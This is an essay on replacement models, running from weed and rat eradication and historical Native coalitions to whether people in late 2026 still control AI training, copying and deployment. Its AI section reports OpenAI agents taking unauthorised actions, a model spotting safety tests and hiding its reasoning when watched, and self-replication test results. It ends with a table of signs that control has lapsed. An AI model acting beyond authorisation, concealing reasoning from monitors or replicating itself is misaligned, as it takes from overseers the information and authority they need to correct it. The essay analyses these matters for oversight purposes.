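Delay is fatal to the residents only in the first and last rows, where their ability to respond depends on their remaining share. If alarm alone drives the response, a late start makes no difference to the residents in the long run, but they never expel the newcomers. A claim that it is "too late" to stop a replacement therefore needs evidence about who is responding and what they depend on, as well as about the newcomers' share.

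### Eradicating invasive species

Conservationists' conditions for eradication closely match those in the model. In their introduction to *Turning the Tide* (2002), Clout and Veitch say that a campaign must remove animals or plants faster than they reproduce, put the entire population at risk and prevent reinvasion. In the model's terms, the newcomers' growth must be negative, they must have no refuge, and immigration must stop. A campaign also needs proper planning and a commitment to finish.

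In the same volume, Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of 18 weeds that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted an infestation as eradicated when nobody had found the weed there for three years.

| Infested area | Infestations eradicated | Average work per eradicated infestation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 of 15 | 63 hours |
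| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 of 7 | 180 hours |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 5 of 14 | 1,496 hours |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 3 of 13 | 1,845 hours |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 of 4 | None eradicated |

The other 29 campaigns were still under way, so they may not have failed. But the three successes above 100 hectares were easier than they look, because the weeds were so scattered that workers had to treat less than one hectare in each case.

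These results show that small infestations are much easier to remove, but they don't reveal a sharp tipping point. Differences between species could hide one, since each species would have its own tipping point. Large infestations were also harder to remove for a different reason than in the model. The department's resources did not shrink as the weeds spread, but they had to cover more land. In the unfinished campaigns, workers had put in 648 hours per hectare on infestations of 1.1 to 100 hectares, but only 16 hours per hectare on those over 1,000 hectares.

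More work per hectare might therefore succeed even on a large infestation. Rejmánek and Pitcairn cite an Australian campaign against *Bassia scoparia*, a weed that covered 3,277 hectares. After eight years and 15,536 hours of work, the campaign had cleared 98 per cent of the affected properties.

EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes a dataset of 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Therese Pluess and colleagues, who assembled it, found that campaigns against local infestations succeeded more often, but that reaction time by itself had no significant effect. This may be because, as in the model, a delay matters through how far the newcomers spread during it, and a slow species may not spread far in ten years.

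People have become very good at removing invasive vertebrates from islands. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872. Of the 1,227 that had a clear result and no later reinvasion, 88 per cent succeeded. The rate was 82 per cent on inhabited islands, where campaigns are more complicated.

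The 88 per cent figure leaves out another 167 cases in which animals later returned. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 78 per cent. For rats, reinvasions outnumbered outright failures by 135 to 74, so arrivals from outside undid more campaigns than poor trapping or poisoning did. Spatz and colleagues say people underreport failures, so the true success rate may be lower still.

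A response can also grow stronger with practice. By 2002, New Zealanders were removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the first islands they had cleared about 40 years earlier. A model with a fixed k does not account for this kind of learning.

Recognition does not help if people cannot agree to act. Veitch and Clout describe how animal-rights campaigners in Italy prevented the eradication of a small, newly established population of grey squirrels. Biologists had recognised the threat early and expected later control to kill far more squirrels than prompt eradication would.

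### Grey squirrels on Anglesey

On Anglesey, an island of about 710 square kilometres off north Wales, the response began very late but still worked. BBC's *The place that has wiped out grey squirrels* reports that grey squirrels arrived in the mid-1960s and that only about 40 red squirrels remained by 1998. The conservation campaigner Esmé Kirby led the call for a cull. ITV News' *Red squirrels 'thriving' on Anglesey after grey squirrel cull* (2015) reports that many experts thought removing every grey would be impossible, but trappers and landowners succeeded by 2013.

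The number of grey squirrels fell even though funding and trapping varied from year to year. The share of greys with squirrelpox antibodies also fell steadily from 2003, reaching 4 per cent by 2010, so the cull reduced the threat from disease as well as from competition. The island now has about 700 adult red squirrels. Campaign for National Parks' *Win or bust* explains that conservationists had also released reds to increase their numbers, so the cull does not account for the whole recovery.

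The response on Anglesey depended on people, whose ability to set traps did not decline with the number of red squirrels. If it had depended on the reds, they would have been far past the tipping point. Anglesey therefore fits the constant response much better than the weakening one. The narrow strait between the island and the mainland also helped by limiting how many greys could return.

### What a coalition has to overcome

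A threatened people usually has to organise its own response, and some of its members may side with the newcomers. Suppose, in the model, that only some residents join the response and that each resident who helps the newcomers cancels out one who resists. With newcomers at 10 per cent, the response succeeds only if resisters outnumber helpers by at least 56 per cent of all residents. If 75 per cent resist and 20 per cent help, the difference is 55 per cent and the response just fails, but it would succeed if the 20 per cent stayed neutral.

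### The Pueblo Revolt

The Pueblo peoples of New Mexico drove out Spanish colonists in 1680. Over about 80 years of Spanish rule, colonists had demanded their labour and missionaries had suppressed their religion. Drought and Apache raids made life harder in the 1670s, and many Pueblos blamed the Spaniards for disrupting the ceremonies they believed prevented such disasters.

In 1675 Spanish officials convicted 47 Pueblo religious leaders of sorcery. They whipped and released some of them, including Popay, who is said to have spent the next five years organising a revolt, according to New Mexico History's *Pueblo Revolt of 1680*. The Pueblos lived in dozens of self-governing towns and spoke several languages, so Popay's allies used Spanish to communicate. They sent runners to the towns with knotted cords, and each town was to untie one knot a day until the day of the revolt.

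Most towns joined the revolt, from Taos in the north to the Hopi villages in the west. The Piro and four southern Tiwa towns did not, and southern Tiwa leaders warned the Spaniards, who captured two runners. Popay responded by starting the revolt a day early. The people of Pecos seem to have helped both sides. In a 1696 letter that appears in a National Park Service history, a friar wrote that the people of Pecos had warned the Spaniards in 1680 but stayed silent when asked what had become of a Spanish family living in their town.

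The rebels killed about 400 colonists, and the other 2,000 or so fled. The colony could arm only about 170 men against at least 2,000 Pueblo fighters, but coordination among the towns probably also made much of the difference. Spain had even fewer colonists in 1599, when some 70 soldiers destroyed the town of Acoma, which had fought without the others.

The alliance weakened after the Spaniards left. Drought and raids continued, some towns resisted Popay's demand to abandon everything Spanish, and the Pueblos removed him as leader within about a year. In 1692 Diego de Vargas returned with 60 soldiers and 100 Native auxiliaries, and one town after another submitted. According to the National Park Service's *Their Own Worst Enemies*, two Taos leaders even warned him of a plot against him. He had to fight when he brought settlers back in 1693, and he put down a second revolt in 1696.

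The Pueblos had 12 years without Spanish rule, but some of their gains lasted much longer. Returning missionaries did not try to rule the towns again, and Spain granted the Pueblos land and appointed an official to defend them in court. The Hopi never returned to Spanish rule.

### Tecumseh's confederacy

In the early nineteenth century, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh and his brother Tenskwatawa, a prophet, tried to unite Native peoples against US expansion. Tecumseh recognised that American officials were acquiring land by dealing with one group at a time. The Treaty of Fort Wayne transferred about three million acres in this way in 1809. He argued that the land belonged to all Native peoples together, so no single group could sell it.

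Supporters came from many nations around the Great Lakes, including the Potawatomi, Kickapoo and Ho-Chunk. But most Shawnee followed Black Hoof, who sought peace with the Americans. In 1811 Tecumseh travelled south to recruit the Choctaw, Chickasaw and Creeks, but only one faction of the Creeks later went to war against the United States. While he was away, American troops burned Prophetstown, the confederacy's main settlement.

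The confederacy then allied with Britain in the War of 1812 and helped capture Detroit. It fell apart after Tecumseh died in battle in October 1813, about five years after he and his brother founded Prophetstown. British peace negotiators asked for a protected Native territory but dropped the demand.

Tecumseh recognised how Native peoples were losing their land, but very late. Ohio alone had 230,760 settlers by 1810, five times as many as ten years earlier. Siding with the newcomers did not protect the Choctaws and Cherokees either. Their fighters helped the United States defeat the hostile Creeks in 1813 and 1814, yet the government forced most of both peoples west of the Mississippi in the 1830s.

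### The Māori King movement

The founders of the Māori King movement, or Kīngitanga, wanted to stop land sales and end fighting between tribes by uniting them under one leader. In 1858 they made the Waikato chief Pōtatau Te Wherowhero the first king.

Waikato, Ngāti Maniapoto and other tribes of the central North Island supported him, and many placed their land under his protection. Ngāpuhi in the far north mostly stayed out. Much of Te Arawa, around Rotorua, sided with the government and in 1864 blocked east coast fighters going to help the king's supporters.

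Colonial forces invaded Waikato in July 1863, and the government later confiscated about 1.2 million acres there. Pōtatau's son Tāwhiao withdrew with his followers into what became known as the King Country, where they kept out government officials and settlers for nearly 20 years. The movement still has a monarch, and in 1995 the government apologised for the invasion and agreed to a settlement worth 170 million dollars.

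### Why the coalitions' gains differed

| Coalition | Newcomers when it formed | Residents who helped them | How long its gains lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pueblo Revolt | About one person in eight | Some southern Tiwa leaders | 12 years without Spanish rule; some rights lasted longer |
| Tecumseh's confederacy | A large majority in Ohio, but fewer farther west | Many Shawnee, Choctaw and Cherokee, and some Creeks | About 5 years |
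| Māori King movement | About half the population | Much of Te Arawa | 5 years in Waikato and nearly 20 more in the King Country; the movement survives |

The first figure assumes about 17,000 Pueblos and 2,400 colonists.

The coalition that faced the smallest share of newcomers won the clearest victory, as a model with a tipping point would predict. But three cases chosen because they are well known cannot establish a rule. The Pueblos also lived much farther from the newcomers' main population than Tecumseh's allies did, so their opponents had to wait longer for reinforcements.

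The Pueblo alliance broke up after removing the threat that had united it. The model cannot represent this because it keeps k fixed. A coalition may need to stay together after it wins, because the newcomers can return. None of these three could stop reinforcements at their source, whether in Mexico, the eastern United States or Britain.

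## Whether people control the growth and copying of AI systems

None of those coalitions could stop reinforcements at their source, but people still can with AI systems, because every running copy needs chips and electricity that people supply. Copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, costs almost nothing, but each running copy occupies hardware. Computing power therefore limits how many copies can work at once, much as a carrying capacity limits a population, except that people decide whether to raise this limit.

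### Who controls what

| What AI systems depend on | Who controlled it in late 2026 | Whether a decision can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia, which designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them; the US government restricts exports | Sellers can stop at any time, but delivered chips keep working for years |
| Electricity | Utilities, the authorities that issue permits, and companies with their own generators | Yes; operators can cut power to a data centre and restore it |
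| Weights of a hosted model | The developer | Yes, unless somebody steals a copy |
| Weights of an openly released model | Anyone who has downloaded them | No |
| Training a successor | The developer's managers | They can stop a run, but rivals may already have learned from earlier ones |
| Deployment | The developer, subject to EU law and some state laws | Yes for a hosted model; no for one already downloaded |

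A hosted model runs on machines that its developer owns or rents, and customers reach it over the internet, so they all lose access at once if the developer withdraws it. If the developer has released the weights, withdrawing the model from its own website doesn't affect the copies on other people's machines.

Open release also weakens control over hosted models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most Chinese AI companies release their best models for anyone to download, and those models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If this pattern continues, a dangerous ability that an American company keeps on its own servers may appear in a roughly comparable downloadable model about half a year later. Nobody could then eradicate that model, because they would have to reach every downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy still needs chips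 to run it, so control over chips matters more once a model's weights are public.

Theft would have a similar effect, at least for the thief. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave theft as one reason for delaying its next training run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. That is a serious effort, though the number also suggests that the company's systems had many weaknesses.

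### When nine developers stop and one does not

Suppose that ten developers start with equal computing capacity. Nine stand still while the tenth doubles its capacity every four months. After t months the tenth developer's share of the total is

2^(t/4) / (9 + 2^(t/4))

This is the constant-advantage equation with an advantage of about 2.1 a year. The second column of figures shows what happens if the nine slow to doubling every eight months instead of stopping.

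| Time | Tenth developer's share if the nine stand still | Share if the nine double every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 47% | 24% |
| 2 years | 88% | 47% |
| 3 years | 98% | 72% |

Restraint by 90 per cent of an industry therefore protects the other 10 per cent from competition. A short pause changes the shares much less. If nine of the ten developers stop for six weeks and then resume at the tenth's pace, the tenth's share rises from 10 to 12 per cent and stays there. If only one developer stops for six weeks while the other nine keep doubling, its share falls from 10 to 8 per cent.

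In the example, the tenth developer can get as many chips as it wants, but all ten developers probably buy from the same few suppliers. Suppose that each developer starts with one unit of capacity and that factories can add ten units a year. In the first year, the tenth developer can buy the seven units it needs to grow from one to eight, because the others have stopped buying. In the second year it needs 56 more but can get only ten, so it finishes with 18 units, or 67 per cent of the total, instead of the 88 per cent it would have with unlimited chips. Suppliers could stop its growth altogether by refusing to sell to it, but the other nine developers have no way to stop it.

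The example also treats the tenth developer's progress as independent of the rest, which is wrong if that developer learns from its rivals, as Chinese companies appear to do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, although the leading US companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. That gap in computing power alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The article cites an estimate that attributes the difference of six and a half months to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies would have fewer new advances to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) makes the same argument and adds that there would be less worth stealing.

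The size of the American lead in computing power is uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one, the same ratio as in the example. If American capacity stood still and Chinese capacity doubled every four months, China would catch up in about 13 months from nine to one and in 16 months from 16 to one. But doubling that fast means an eightfold increase in a year, which is hard to imagine for companies already short of chips. ChinaTalk also points out that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its computers loses less capability than that share suggests.

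ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. That seems right as long as export controls work. Parrack discusses what would happen if the controls failed, or if China pooled its computers while the United States could not. The danger from a single holdout therefore depends more on whether it can buy chips and whether it is ahead of other developers than on how many developers agree to stop.

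### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026 and again in September after its AI agents took actions it had not authorised. It has since told more than 100 organisations about such activity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety during the first pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed that decision to the results of internal safety tests.

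Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that he said no incident had prompted. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable.

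These decisions are good evidence that developers can still stop, because training stopped when managers ordered a pause and started again when they chose. They are much weaker evidence that developers will stop for long enough to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a forecasting model to estimate how far each measure would delay later milestones. His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a stricter rule that would let companies use at most 15 per cent of their computing power to make AI more capable.

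| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model works on its successors | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated; 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | About a year |

The first delay is short because most research continues during it. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments will go on and make up some of the lost time. Lifland says that his model probably underestimates the effect a little and that all his figures are very uncertain. But even if six weeks caused ten times as much delay as he calculates, the delay would be less than a month. He and his colleagues also want a far longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so they have no reason to overstate the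 effect of its measures.

Other critics doubt that a pause on these terms is control. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

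Outsiders may soon be able to check more of what happens inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent reviewers with roughly the access of an employee. In an early pilot review at OpenAI, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

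### Whether a company can afford to wait

Hendrycks's argument and the gradual disempowerment argument both depend on the premise that competition leaves companies little choice. Anthropic's record in 2026 partly contradicts this. In a post cited by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News described as the largest stock market listing in history. A company that can withhold its best model for four months and still raise that much money has a real choice, at least over a few months.

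Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the training delay, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. The company's prospectus, which may be a better guide to the longer term, warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. OpenAI's leaders similarly write in *People must remain in control of the future* that their September pause put them at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they do not know whether other companies follow comparable standards.

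Both companies have also left themselves free to loosen their safety commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its later delay was therefore entirely voluntary. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments and does not promise to keep them. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

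These clauses make sense for each company, since a developer that paused alone would lose customers and chips to the others. But if every company may lower its standards to match the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. Amodei likewise argues, according to Diario TI's summary, that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores it could endanger the public.

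An agreement among companies would solve part of this problem, but it might be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to restrict output, which US antitrust law forbids. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so Congress might have to create a new one. In August, Siegler observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the industry had slowed down without a formal agreement. There was still no such agreement in early December, although the heads of several companies had by then called for a slower pace.

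### What governments can stop

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These rules apply to models on the European market, so they give the Commission much less power over a model that an American company uses only for its own research. A recall order also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

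Lotz writes that US states have led AI regulation so far. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These plans and reports help officials recognise a threat, but neither law lets them halt a training run. Some politicians in Washington want federal law to override state rules, whereas Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

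The main federal measure of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and carries no penalties, though a company that breaks it risks embarrassment. That risk may be enough to make a company keep its auditor, but it is unlikely to stop a training run worth billions of dollars.

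Rivalry with China is the usual reason for not going further. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He supports a law that would let the government block training, along with controls on chip exports. Lifland argues that the risks cannot become very small without an international agreement, because making AI safe would take many more years than the American lead allows.

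Much of this is still only proposed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI would mean or how anyone would enforce it. Until somebody does, the power to stop an American company from training a model rests mostly with the company's own leaders.

### How much of the work AI does itself

People could formally remain in charge of the growth and copying of AI systems while the systems do more of the work. In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and humans still supervised the work that Claude "led".

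Projecting this forward with the constant-advantage equation has the same faults as Fenton's projection. The log-odds of Claude's share rose by at least 3.5 in six months and need to rise by another 5.6 to reach 99 per cent. At the same rate that would take about nine and a half months, until the early summer of 2027. This estimate relies on two figures from one company. It also assumes that the remaining tasks are as easy to hand over as the first ones and that nobody decides to keep them, although Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small decision of this kind.

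The share of work that AI systems do matters less than whether people can check it. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra model identified safety tests as tests about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI says that models are becoming harder to monitor. If that continues, managers could keep the authority to stop a project but lose the information they need to decide when to use it. In the model of a deliberate response, this loss would lengthen the delay before recognition.

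A system that could copy itself without help would be a more direct challenge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The Institute cautions that the tests were simplified and run in controlled settings, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The results concern only ability and don't indicate that any system has tried to replicate outside a test. They also predate the models of 2026.

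### Which assumptions fail today

Simple replacement models assume that populations change through births and deaths. Of their assumptions, this one fails most clearly for AI, because a new copy runs when a person or company gives it hardware or sets up software that does so. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the whole AI population would count as arrivals, and people control how many arrive. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that present systems are domesticated. A measured growth rate therefore reflects decisions that buyers and developers have made so far and can change.

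People also respond, but their response has been weak, since the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks. The advantage varies with the supply of chips and how quickly followers can copy leaders, and governments can influence both.

Two other assumptions of simple replacement models are only partly wrong. The first is that no outside actor can intervene. In Europe, the Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model, but no American official has a comparable power over training. The second is that all competitors mix freely, whereas borders and export controls separate AI developers. This separation has a drawback for people as well as a benefit, because a refuge usually protects the resident population, but a country without rules or a file on a private server could protect the newcomer, in this case AI.

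A replacement model with a fixed advantage therefore describes AI in late 2026 poorly. Decisions by a few companies keep it from applying, though openly released AI models are already an exception. The companies could reverse most of those decisions next month.

### Signs that control had lapsed

Faster progress, more copies, and a higher share of research could all happen because people wanted them, so none of these would by itself show that people had lost control. The observations below would be much stronger evidence of that.

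| Observation | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Copies keep running after their owner and the authorities have tried to remove them | People no longer control how many there are |
| A developer orders a pause and training continues | Managers no longer control training |
| A model's successor enters training without any person having approved it | People no longer choose which systems multiply |
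| A company resumes training because of its rivals, although its own safety conditions are unmet | Competition sets the pace |
| A government cannot withdraw a harmful model because essential services depend on it | Deployment has become irreversible |
| A developer ignores a lawful order to stop, without consequences | Outside intervention has failed |

The first three would mean that people had lost control to AI systems. In the others, people would still direct the systems, but competition or dependence would leave them little choice about how. These less dramatic failures are more likely to come first because they require no new AI abilities. The fourth may also be the hardest to detect, because a company that resumes too early can say that its conditions are met, and at present usually only the company knows whether they are.

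Larsen and Dean propose a partial remedy in which companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor verifies the figures. An audit could confirm that a training run had stopped, and it might reveal unapproved uses of computing power. It could not cover copies of open models on private machines, for which investigators would have to rely on records of who bought the chips.
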